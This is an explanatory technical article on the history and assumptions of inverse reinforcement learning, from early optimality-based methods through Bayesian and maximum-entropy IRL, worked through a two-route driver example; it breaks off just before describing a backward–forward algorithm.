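# Maximum-entropy and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: what they assume about the expert

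## Inferring a reward from an expert who never errs (2000–2006)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical description of what someone wants, from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The IRL literature calls the observed person or system the "expert" or "demonstrator", regardless of their skill at the task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications that include teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a pilot's recorded flights and predicting taxi drivers' routes.

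People often find it easier to perform a task than to say what counts as performing it well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example. A driver weighs speed, following distance, lane, distance from the kerb and other factors. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but did not believe they could write down the weights. A reward function also transfers better than a learned policy, because a slight change in the environment can make the policy useless while the reward function stays valid (Arora and Doshi).

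Inferring what someone wants from their behaviour requires a rule that links the two, called the behavioural model. The earliest work on IRL used the simplest rule available, that the expert always takes a best action. The Bayesian method of 2007 and the maximum-entropy method of 2008, now the two classic approaches, both relaxed that rule for reasons that emerged in the work of the preceding years.

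### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this research models sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a car on a motorway, the state might be its lane and the positions of nearby cars, and the actions might be steering towards a particular lane. The transition probabilities describe how the traffic moves. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

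A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from starting in state s and following π. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q* in each state.

Suppose the right-hand lane gives a reward of 1 per step, the middle lane gives none, γ is 0.9 and the road is empty. A car that stays in the right-hand lane forever gets a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the middle lane, moving right immediately has a Q* of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting one step has a Q* of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because Q* assumes that the car moves over on the next step. Waiting is therefore a mistake, but it loses only 0.9.

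Real problems have too many states for a separate reward in each, so researchers usually describe a state by a few features φ₁, …, φₖ (is the car in the right lane? has it hit something?) and make the reward a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = w·φ(s)

The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature along the paths that the policy produces. Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights w.

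### The inverse problem and its trivial answers

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took an MDP without its reward function, together with a policy that they assumed to be optimal, and looked for every reward function under which that policy is optimal. With finitely many states, and a reward that depends only on the state, the answer is a set of linear inequalities. Label the expert's action in each state a₁, let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action and Pₐ the matrix under some alternative a, and write the rewards as a vector R. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a and in every state,

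(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Always taking a₁ gives a vector of values V that satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The inequality is therefore P₁V ≥ PₐV, which means that in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high after the expert's action as after any other. If departing from the policy once can't increase the value, departing from it repeatedly can't either, so the condition is sufficient as well as necessary.

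If R = 0, the left side of the inequality is zero in every state, so the condition holds for any observed policy, because every policy is optimal when there is no reward to gain. A reward of 7 in every state also satisfies the condition, because every action then leads to equally valuable states. Multiplying any reward that satisfies the condition by a positive number gives another that does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identifies this degeneracy, the existence of a large set of rewards that all fit, as a key issue in every version of the problem. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, Stuart Russell had already observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

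How many useful rewards remain depends on the policy. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) sorts finite problems into cases by the geometry of the inequalities. In the first, infinitely many rewards make the observed policy strictly better than every alternative. In the second, some nonzero rewards fit, but under each of them another policy does equally well. In the third, the paper says that no nonzero reward fits. Since a nonzero constant always fits, this case is better understood as one where only constant rewards fit. An example is a car that switches between two lanes at every step when it could have stayed in one, because if either lane were better, the car would do best to stay there.

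To choose among the remaining reward functions, Ng and Russell added further criteria. Their linear programme maximises the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty on the total size of the rewards. A cap on each reward stops the gap from growing without limit. The penalty pushes most rewards to zero, and in one of their examples only one state has a nonzero reward. These criteria are sensible, but they are Ng and Russell's preferences, and the expert's behaviour doesn't support one criterion over another.

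### A driver with two routes

A small example shows how assuming that the expert never errs affects what we infer from real data. A driver makes the same trip ten times, taking route A eight times and route B twice. The driver's true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. Each trip involves one decision, so each route's Q* is its reward. An observer sees the choices but not the rewards, and wants to infer the rewards.

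Under strict optimality, any route the driver takes even once must be a best route. The eight trips by A therefore require A's reward to be at least as high as B's, and the two trips by B require B's to be at least as high as A's. The two rewards must then be equal, so the observer has to conclude that the driver does not care which route to take. This rules out the true reward and leaves only the all-zero reward and other constant rewards, which are useless answers that are consistent with every policy.

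The proportions make no difference. If the driver took A 999 times in a thousand and B once, perhaps after missing a turn, the two inequalities and the conclusion would be the same. A longer record makes the problem worse because it gives the driver more chances to slip, and one slip is enough to remove the inferred preference for A.

Ng and Russell named suboptimality in the agent's actions as an important problem for further research, as Jordan Alexander notes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Over the next six years, researchers found two ways to tolerate an imperfect expert, neither of which described the errors themselves.

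### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng stopped trying to recover the reward. They wanted a policy that performs as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, and they assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, each between 0 and 1, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of them. Then

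|value of π̃ − value of the expert| = |w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last uses the bound on the weights. The result holds for every permitted w, so the learner doesn't need to know the true one. For example, if the expert cares only about motorway miles and turns, a learner that matches the expert's average for both does as well as the expert, however much the expert likes or dislikes either.

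To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls to ε or below. For k features, Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes at most on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds, and that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrated trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1−δ. The output is the collection of policies. A person can inspect them and pick one, or the learner can choose among them at random at the start of each run, in proportions that reproduce the expert's feature expectations.

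The theory does not need an optimal expert. Abbeel and Ng describe theirs as "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to optimise a reward, and their guarantee holds however often the expert fails. However, the expert's failures become part of what the learner is meant to match. In the two-route example, let the single feature be 1 for route A and 0 for route B, so that the driver's feature expectation is 0.8. The algorithm soon has both "always A" and "always B" in its collection of policies, finds no weight under which the driver beats both, and stops. Mixing the two policies in the driver's proportions gives a learner that takes B on a fifth of its trips and gets an average reward of 0.8 per trip, as the driver does. The collection contains the better policy, "always A", but only someone who already knows that A is better can pick it out.

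Their driving experiment shows how little the method assumes about the quality of the demonstrations. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in a simulator in each of five styles. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, and the "nasty" style consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. In every case the algorithm found a policy that resembled the demonstration. For the chosen policy, the weight on collisions was −0.077 in the nice style and +0.234 in the nasty one. These weights make intuitive sense, though the theory guarantees nothing about them. Since nobody had specified a true reward, the researchers could judge success only by eye and by comparing feature expectations.

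### Margins, and slack for the exceptions

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) had the more practical aim of getting outdoor robots to plan routes as a human would. This meant learning a cost for each kind of terrain, so that the lowest-cost path on a new map would look like the one a person would draw. They did not claim that the teacher was really maximising a reward; the learned costs only had to make a planner imitate the teacher.

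Their method asks that the demonstrated path beat every other path by a margin, and that the margin grow with how different the other path is. Let f(y) be the feature totals of a path y, and L(y) a loss such as the number of places that y visits and the teacher did not. For each demonstration the weights must satisfy

w·f(demonstrated path) + ζ ≥ w·f(y) + L(y) for every path y

The all-zero reward no longer satisfies the inequality without slack, because setting w = 0 would require zero to be at least as large as a positive loss. The slack term ζ allows for demonstrations that no weights can satisfy. It can be as large as necessary, but the optimisation penalises violations by minimising the total slack (or the total of its squares) along with the size of the weights.

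On satellite images, this worked from a single example path. A planner trained on a path that followed a road also followed roads in a part of the map it had not seen, and one trained on a path that stayed among the trees did the same there. A classifier that predicted the teacher's next move directly was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time but still produced poor routes.

The margin method runs into trouble when demonstrations conflict. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that it has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They thought this was common because people act imperfectly and a planner's model often leaves out something that mattered to them.

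The two routes make a fair test. Treat each trip as a demonstration, with a loss of 1 for the other route, fix B's reward at 0 and let d be A's. A trip by A needs d to be at least 1, and a trip by B needs d to be at most −1. No d does both, so slack has to cover the difference, and the total is

8 × max(0, 1 − d) + 2 × max(0, 1 + d)

If the penalty on the size of the weights is small enough to ignore, the minimum is at d = 1, which matches the true value only because the loss was set at 1. With a loss of 5 the answer would be 5. With a loss of 1, the answer would still be 1 if the driver had taken A six times in ten, or all ten times, so the observer can learn from the split which route the driver prefers but not how strongly. Squaring the slack gives d = 0.6 for the eight-to-two split and 0.2 for six to four, so the answer now depends on the split, but it still scales with the loss the researcher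 chose. Neither version assigns a probability to the two trips by B. Both penalize those trips as violations, without describing how a driver who prefers A comes to take B.

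## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: an expert who sometimes errs (2007)

The methods of 2000 to 2006 gave poor answers for the driver who took route A eight times and route B twice, because none of them included a model of mistakes. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) added one. It treated every observed action as evidence about the expert's reward function and gave every action some probability, higher for better actions. Under this model, the two trips by B are evidence that the driver prefers B, but the eight trips by A can outweigh them.

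"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" lists as an advantage of its method that it doesn't "need to assume that the expert is infallible". The method also doesn't need the expert's complete policy. It needs only a list of states with the action the expert took in each, and it can combine evidence from several experts.

Ramachandran and Amir also concluded that the output should be a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single one, because different reward functions can explain the same behavior. In their opening example, an expert keeps returning to one state, where its action leads at random back to that state or to one of two others. A high reward in any one of the three states would explain this.

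### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The distribution comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The prior, P(R), is how plausible each reward function R is before the observer sees any behaviour. The likelihood, P(actions | R), is the probability that an expert with reward R would act as this one did. Their product, rescaled to add up to 1, is the posterior, which is how plausible each reward function is given the behaviour.

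To define the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir made two assumptions about how the expert behaves. First, the expert tries to maximise total reward under R, which excludes, for example, someone who sometimes acts at random to explore. Second, the expert follows a stationary policy, meaning that the probability of each action depends only on the current state and not on the time or on earlier events. The second assumption lets the observer multiply the probabilities of the individual actions to get the probability of the whole record.

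So the expert may fail, but must be trying, and the failures must follow a particular rule:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q\*(s,a′))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model, named after a distribution in physics in which β is the inverse of temperature. Ramachandran and Amir, who write α with a subscript where most later work writes β, described it as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose actions of high value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the expert comes closer to always taking a best action. Ramachandran and Amir justified the exponential form by saying that it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". Other rules would also satisfy the assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, in which the value people place on each option is randomly disturbed and they choose the option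 that then has the highest value.

Ramachandran and Amir wrote the likelihood's denominator as a constant and dropped it in their analysis of the sampler, although it depends on the reward function. Without it, the likelihood favours rewards that are high everywhere. For example, a reward of 1 for both routes would give the driver's ten trips a score of exp(10β), while the true reward, 1 for A and 0 for B, would give only exp(8β). Choi and Kim wrote out the full sum in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), and later researchers use this form.

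Ramachandran and Amir suggested several priors over rewards. An observer who knows nothing about the rewards can use a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax. A Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero suits the many real problems in which most states have almost no reward. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak at zero and fatter tails, so it favours a few large rewards among many negligible ones. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, they suggested a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. However, the density they gave is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones.

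All of these priors treat the reward of each state as independent of the others. The last one, which they took from the Ising model of magnetism, does not:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. J determines how strongly the rewards of neighbours are coupled, and H shifts the overall level of the rewards. With this sign convention, a negative J favours neighbours whose rewards have the same sign.

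### The two routes again

Suppose the observer considers only two hypotheses about the driver and finds them equally plausible at first. Either A is better than B by 1, or B is better than A by 1. Under the first hypothesis the driver takes A with probability e^β/(e^β + 1) and B with probability 1/(e^β + 1). Under the second, these are swapped. Each trip by A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e^β, and each trip by B divides them by e^β. After eight trips by A and two by B the odds are

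e^(8β) / e^(2β) = e^(6β)

At β = 1 the odds are about 403 to 1 in favour of A. At β = 0.1 they are e^0.6, or about 1.8 to 1, which gives A a probability of only 65 per cent. The odds differ for the same behaviour because the observer assumes a less reliable driver in the second case.

A third hypothesis is that the routes are equally good, which is the uninformative answer that strict optimality led to. It gives any particular sequence of ten trips a probability of 1 in 1,024. At β = 1, the observed sequence is six times as probable if A is better by 1, so the data favour that hypothesis over equal routes. At β = 10, the data favour equal routes by nearly half a million to one, because a driver who prefers A by 1 would take B only about once in 22,000 trips, and this driver took it twice in ten. An observer who sets β too high would therefore conclude again that the driver doesn't care.

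The observer can also let the difference in reward, d, take any value. The likelihood is then highest where the predicted share of trips by A equals the observed share of 80 per cent, at βd = ln 4, or about 1.39. For a driver who took A six times in ten, βd would be 0.41. The estimate reflects how lopsided the choices are, which the margin method with plain slack could not do. If the driver took A on all ten trips, the likelihood would keep rising as d grows, and only the prior would keep the estimate finite.

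The trips determine only the product βd. At β = 1 the best estimate of d is 1.39, and at β = 0.1 it is 13.9. In general, doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point about people who label or compare an AI system's outputs, noting that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning a task whose rewards the researcher already knows. When the reward is known, β is easy to estimate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes searching for the value of β whose Boltzmann-rational policy is closest to the demonstrator's actual policy.

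### What β can and cannot express

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β (Q\*(s,a) − Q\*(s,b)))

This captures how often ordinary mistakes occur, since a lower β means more of them. It also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. In the motorway example, waiting one step before moving to the right-hand lane lost 0.9. With β = 1 and only those two options, the driver waits about 29 per cent of the time. If waiting lost 5 instead, the driver would wait less than 1 per cent of the time.

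The model uses a single β for every state, although people are more reliable in some situations than others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant with a function β(s), which can represent a driver who is careful on an empty road and erratic at a complicated junction.

But as long as β is zero or more, whether it varies or not, the better action is at least as probable as the worse one, so no such β describes someone who usually takes the worse action. Suppose that B is the better route for our driver, who takes A eight times in ten out of habit or because of a mistaken belief about traffic. At β = 1 the observer still concludes by 403 to 1 that A is better. More data makes this worse, and after a hundred trips in the same proportions the odds in favour of the wrong answer are e^60, or about 10²⁶ to 1.

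Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give a similar example about prediction in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. Someone walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better, and the observer already knows the rewards. A Boltzmann model still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan applied the model to whole paths, but the 2007 model has the same property, since each action is independent of the previous ones once R is fixed. When the observer doesn't know the rewards, the model can explain the four days only by inferring a reward that favours route A, and it counts each day as new evidence for that reward even if the person is following a habit.

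The model is also somewhat inconsistent, because Q\* is the value of an action if the expert acts optimally afterwards, but the model's expert goes on making mistakes. In the motorway example, a driver who is likely to dawdle again on the next step loses more by waiting than the 0.9 that Q\* implies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares IRL with related work in economics, contrasts the 2007 model with later ones in which the value of an action takes the randomness of future choices into account. It describes the 2007 model as treating random choice as an "optimization error", whereas in the later models randomness is part of what the expert is optimising.

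### From the posterior to a policy

A robot needs a single policy, but Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produces a distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir therefore asked which policy has the smallest average loss when the true reward is drawn from the posterior. The loss is the gap, in each state, between the value of the optimal policy for the true reward and the value of the chosen policy. According to their Theorem 3, the best choice is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward, which is the average of all reward functions, weighted by posterior probability.

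The proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, as Ng and Russell's conditions also do. A policy's average value over possible reward functions therefore equals its value under the average reward function, so a policy that is optimal for the average reward function also has the highest average value. It also minimises the average loss, because the value of the optimal policy for each reward function doesn't depend on which policy the learner picks. Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every way of combining the losses of different states into one number (every p-norm), but the argument works only when the losses are added up. If the loss were the largest shortfall in any state, for instance, another policy could have a lower average loss because its shortfalls in different states occur under the same reward functions.

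With the two hypotheses about the driver, the posterior mean advantage of A is 0.995 at β = 1 and 0.29 at β = 0.1. In both cases the apprentice takes A on every trip and earns an average of 1. The driver earns an average of 0.8, as does an apprentice who matches the driver's features. The value of β matters when other considerations affect the choice of route. For example, if the city puts a toll worth 0.5 on route A, an observer who assumed β = 1 still recommends A, but one who assumed β = 0.1 switches to B.

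Choi and Kim objected to using the posterior mean as the estimate of the reward. In their example, five states lie in a row and the discount factor is 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them, so the best policy is to try to move right in every state. An observer sees the expert do this in all five states, knows the three middle rewards, and starts with priors centred on the true values of the other two. The optimal policy for the posterior mean still chooses the wrong action in the leftmost state, and with a uniform prior it chooses the wrong action in two states. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the reward with the highest posterior probability, gives the right policy in both cases.

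This doesn't conflict with Theorem 3. The posterior includes reward functions under which some of the expert's actions were mistakes, and these affect the mean. That is sensible if the expert might have made mistakes, but in this example the expert made none. With a high enough β, those reward functions would have almost no weight. The rewards that make the expert optimal form a convex set, so any average of them does too.

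The MAP estimate also links the Bayesian method to the earlier ones. According to Theorem 2 of Ramachandran and Amir, when the expert is optimal and the observer knows the expert's whole policy, the algorithm of Ng and Russell gives the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. The paper omits the proof. The prior matches the penalty in Ng and Russell's linear programme, because the logarithm of the Laplace prior is a constant minus a multiple of the total size of the rewards. The match between the likelihood and the rest of the programme's objective seems looser. The objective keeps growing as the gap between the best and second-best action widens, while the logarithm of the normalised likelihood levels off once the gap is large. Rawat and Rust take the theorem to mean that margin maximisation assumes sparse rewards, but the prior corresponds to the penalty, which Ng and Russell added separately.

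### The PolicyWalk sampler

Even with a uniform prior, the posterior mean has no simple formula. Ramachandran and Amir estimated it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander through the possible answers and visit each one in proportion to its probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ and keeps track of the optimal policy as it goes:

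1. Pick a random reward vector R on the grid and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid at random, R̃, and compute the value of every action under R̃ for someone who follows π afterwards.
3. If no action beats π's choice in any state, π is still optimal for R̃. If some action does, compute a new optimal policy, starting the search from π.
4. Move to R̃ with probability min{1, P(R̃)/P(R)}, where P is the posterior probability. Otherwise stay at R.
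5. Repeat from step 2, and average the reward vectors visited.

In step 4 the sampler always accepts a move to a more probable reward function and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. With the two hypotheses about the driver at β = 1, it always accepts a move from "B is better" to "A is better" but accepts the reverse move once in 403 attempts on average. In the long run it therefore spends 403 times as long on "A is better". The sampler uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the observer never has to compute the total over all reward functions. Keeping track of the policy saves work because a small change in the rewards usually leaves the optimal policy the same or nearly so.

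They proved that, with a uniform prior and N states, the number of steps the chain needs to converge to within an error of ε grows only as N² log(1/ε). The proof requires the maximum reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They argued that this is hardly a restriction, because rescaling the rewards afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. But rewards enter the likelihood only through the product βQ\*, so dividing all rewards by 1,000 while keeping β fixed is the same as dividing β by 1,000. The guarantee therefore applies when the observer treats each action as very weak evidence.

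### Tests with two near-optimal experts

For their main experiment, Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew the reward of each state from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two kinds of expert. One learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, with the learning rate set so that it came reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other maximised its expected reward over only the next k steps, with k slightly below the horizon time, roughly the point beyond which discounting makes rewards negligible.

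Ramachandran and Amir ran PolicyWalk with a uniform prior and compared it with Ng and Russell's algorithm. The rewards that PolicyWalk inferred were substantially closer to the true rewards, and the policy it learned lost substantially less value under the true reward. On a 16-state problem, they also plotted samples from the posterior beside the rewards that had actually led to the same behaviour, and the two sets looked very similar.

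A second experiment tested the Ising prior on simulated adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state was a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent had a key, and two states were neighbours if they differed in one feature. Neighbours often have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked doesn't matter once the agent has the treasure. The Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors, which shows that a good prior can add information that the behaviour lacks.

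Neither expert in the main experiment chose its actions by the Boltzmann rule, so the results show that the method tolerates a mild mismatch. But both experts were close to optimal, and Ramachandran and Amir varied the number of states, not the quality of the expert, so the tests could not show how quickly the inferred rewards deteriorate as the expert gets worse. The k-step planner is the more interesting of the two because it makes systematic mistakes by always ignoring distant rewards. With k close to the horizon, it ignores little, but a planner that looked only two or three steps ahead would repeatedly pass up large rewards, and the observer would tend to infer that those rewards were small or absent. The comparison with Ng and Russell's method doesn't isolate the effect of modeling mistakes, because the Bayesian method also averages over many rewards.

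### Later algorithms

Most later work on Bayesian IRL has tried to speed up the computation while keeping the 2007 likelihood. Choi and Kim replaced sampling with gradient ascent on the posterior to find the MAP estimate, and saved time by storing the region of rewards for which each policy is optimal. They tested the method on grids in which each region of cells had its own unknown reward weight. On a 24-by-24 grid with 36 weights, with the same likelihood and Gaussian prior for both methods, the policy from the MAP estimate fell short of the expert's value by 0.16 and the sampler's policy by 2.21. With 144 weights, the shortfalls were 0.45 and 0.54. They report no sampler result for the largest problems on each grid, which had 576 and 1,024 weights.

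They also showed that several earlier algorithms, including maximum margin planning without its loss term, are MAP estimates with different priors and different measures of how well a reward fits the data. In the same framework, the maximum-entropy method of 2008, which applies the exponential to whole paths, is a MAP estimate with a uniform prior.

PolicyWalk is slow because every new reward vector may require solving the MDP again. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by sampling the Q\* values first and working out the rewards from them. Going in that direction takes a single step, because the reward for an action is its Q\* value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

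R(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q\*(s′,a′)]

The ValueWalk algorithm produced samples that matched PolicyWalk's. On a grid of 9 cells it took 0.20 seconds per independent sample, against 0.86 for PolicyWalk. On a grid of 144 cells it took 0.77 seconds, against 246. The 9-cell example also shows why a full distribution is useful. The expert headed for a corner with a reward of 10, where the episode ended. The posterior allowed for either a positive or a mildly negative reward there, because an expert might go to the corner just to escape worse cells.

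If the observer can ask for more demonstrations, the posterior can help decide which ones. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the starting state from which a demonstration should reveal the most about where the apprentice might be making costly mistakes. They proved a limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed for a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, loses less than ε. The limit is proportional to

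1 / (δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

When β is small, halving it roughly quadruples the limit. At β = 0 the limit is infinite, because the expert acts at random and its behaviour carries no information about the reward. They described this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect experts. The guarantee assumes that the expert follows the Boltzmann rule exactly and that the observer knows β.

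Variational methods are faster still. Instead of sampling exactly from the posterior, they fit a simpler distribution to it, such as a Gaussian. AVRIL (2021), the first variational method for IRL, is overconfident because it keeps only a single estimate of the Q\* values. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a distribution over the Q\* values instead. On 100 random grids, their 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states, compared with 52 per cent for AVRIL. Their method also learned to play the Atari game Pong from raw screen images, with an average score of 19.7, close to the 20.0 of IQ-Learn, a strong non-Bayesian method. Bajgar and colleagues call the 2007 likelihood the "standard" Boltzmann rationality model.

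Other recent work uses the same model or a similar one. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, modelled demonstrations from several experts with different goals. Their Dirichlet process prior leaves the number of distinct reward functions open. From 20 demonstrations by two types of simulated expert, the sampler found two groups and assigned every demonstration correctly. With three types, it found the right number of groups but got many assignments wrong because two of the types behaved alike. Katupilla and Lakshminath write that they adopt Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood directly, although they compute the action values with "soft" value iteration, which allows for random choices at later steps. *X-KD* (2026) builds on AVRIL and its Boltzmann policy to train one language model from another. *Generalizing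 Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats the 2007 rule as one of three models of behaviour for IRL.

Most of these algorithms still need the researcher to supply β. Bajgar and colleagues tested what happens when that value is wrong. They simulated experts at four values of β, from nearly random to optimal, and ran their method on each expert assuming each of the four values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With little data, the method did best when it assumed an expert somewhat more erratic than the real one. Overall, a slight underestimate of β did less harm than an overestimate. Every simulated expert followed the Boltzmann rule, so the test doesn't show what happens when the rule itself is wrong.

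## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: matching the expert's behaviour (2008)

The Bayesian method starts from an assumption about how experts make mistakes. A year later, Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar exponential formula without starting from that assumption. They wanted to predict taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh and built on Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. But many different behaviours have the same feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them.

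The choice strongly affects prediction. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same taxi drivers, describes a hypothetical driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drives in circles on interstates for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

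To rule out such solutions, they used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle is to choose, from all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Spreading a month of interstate driving over many trips gives a higher entropy than putting it all into one.

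### From feature averages to an exponential

Let ζ be a path, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions from start to destination. Let f(ζ) be its feature totals, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and let f̃ be the average of these totals over the observed paths. Suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome, as turning at a junction does. The problem is to choose the probabilities P(ζ) that maximise the entropy

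−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃, which makes the features match, and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard way to solve this is to attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features (one number per feature) and λ for the total, and to look for the point where the derivative of

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

with respect to every P(ζ) is zero. The derivative is −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ. Setting it to zero and choosing λ so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

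P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ′)) over all paths ζ′

In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a path ζ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, θ·f(ζ). Two paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) gives a more general form of the derivation. For actions with uncertain outcomes, the 2008 paper used an approximation that later work on causal entropy replaced.

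The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the value of θ. To find it, take the average log probability of the observed paths:

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

Its gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

which is the observed feature average minus the average that the model expects. At the maximum the gradient is zero and the two averages are equal, which is the constraint the derivation started from. The highest-entropy distribution that matches the features is therefore also the one, among all distributions of this exponential form, that makes the observed paths most probable. Fitting works by raising the weight of any feature the model under-predicts and lowering the weight of any it over-predicts. L(θ) has no lesser peaks for the search to get stuck on. The Boltzmann-rational likelihood of 2007 lacks this property, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling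 with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*.

For the driver who took route A eight times and route B twice, let the single feature be 1 for A and 0 for B. The model's share of trips by A is e^θ/(e^θ + 1). At θ = 0 the share is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and θ should rise. At θ = 1 the share is 0.73 and the gradient is 0.07. At θ = 2 the share is 0.88, which is too high. The gradient is zero at θ = ln 4 (about 1.39), where the model takes A on 80 per cent of trips, as the driver did.

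The Boltzmann-rational model gave the same value of βd, because the two models are identical when there is only one decision. The maximum-entropy formula has no β, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1. Ziebart and colleagues used a fitting method that keeps the weights small, much as the prior does in the Bayesian method.

### Adding up every path

The gradient requires the model's expected features, which are an average over all paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The solution is a backward–forward algorithm that works one road at a time. The following version is for trips to a known destination:

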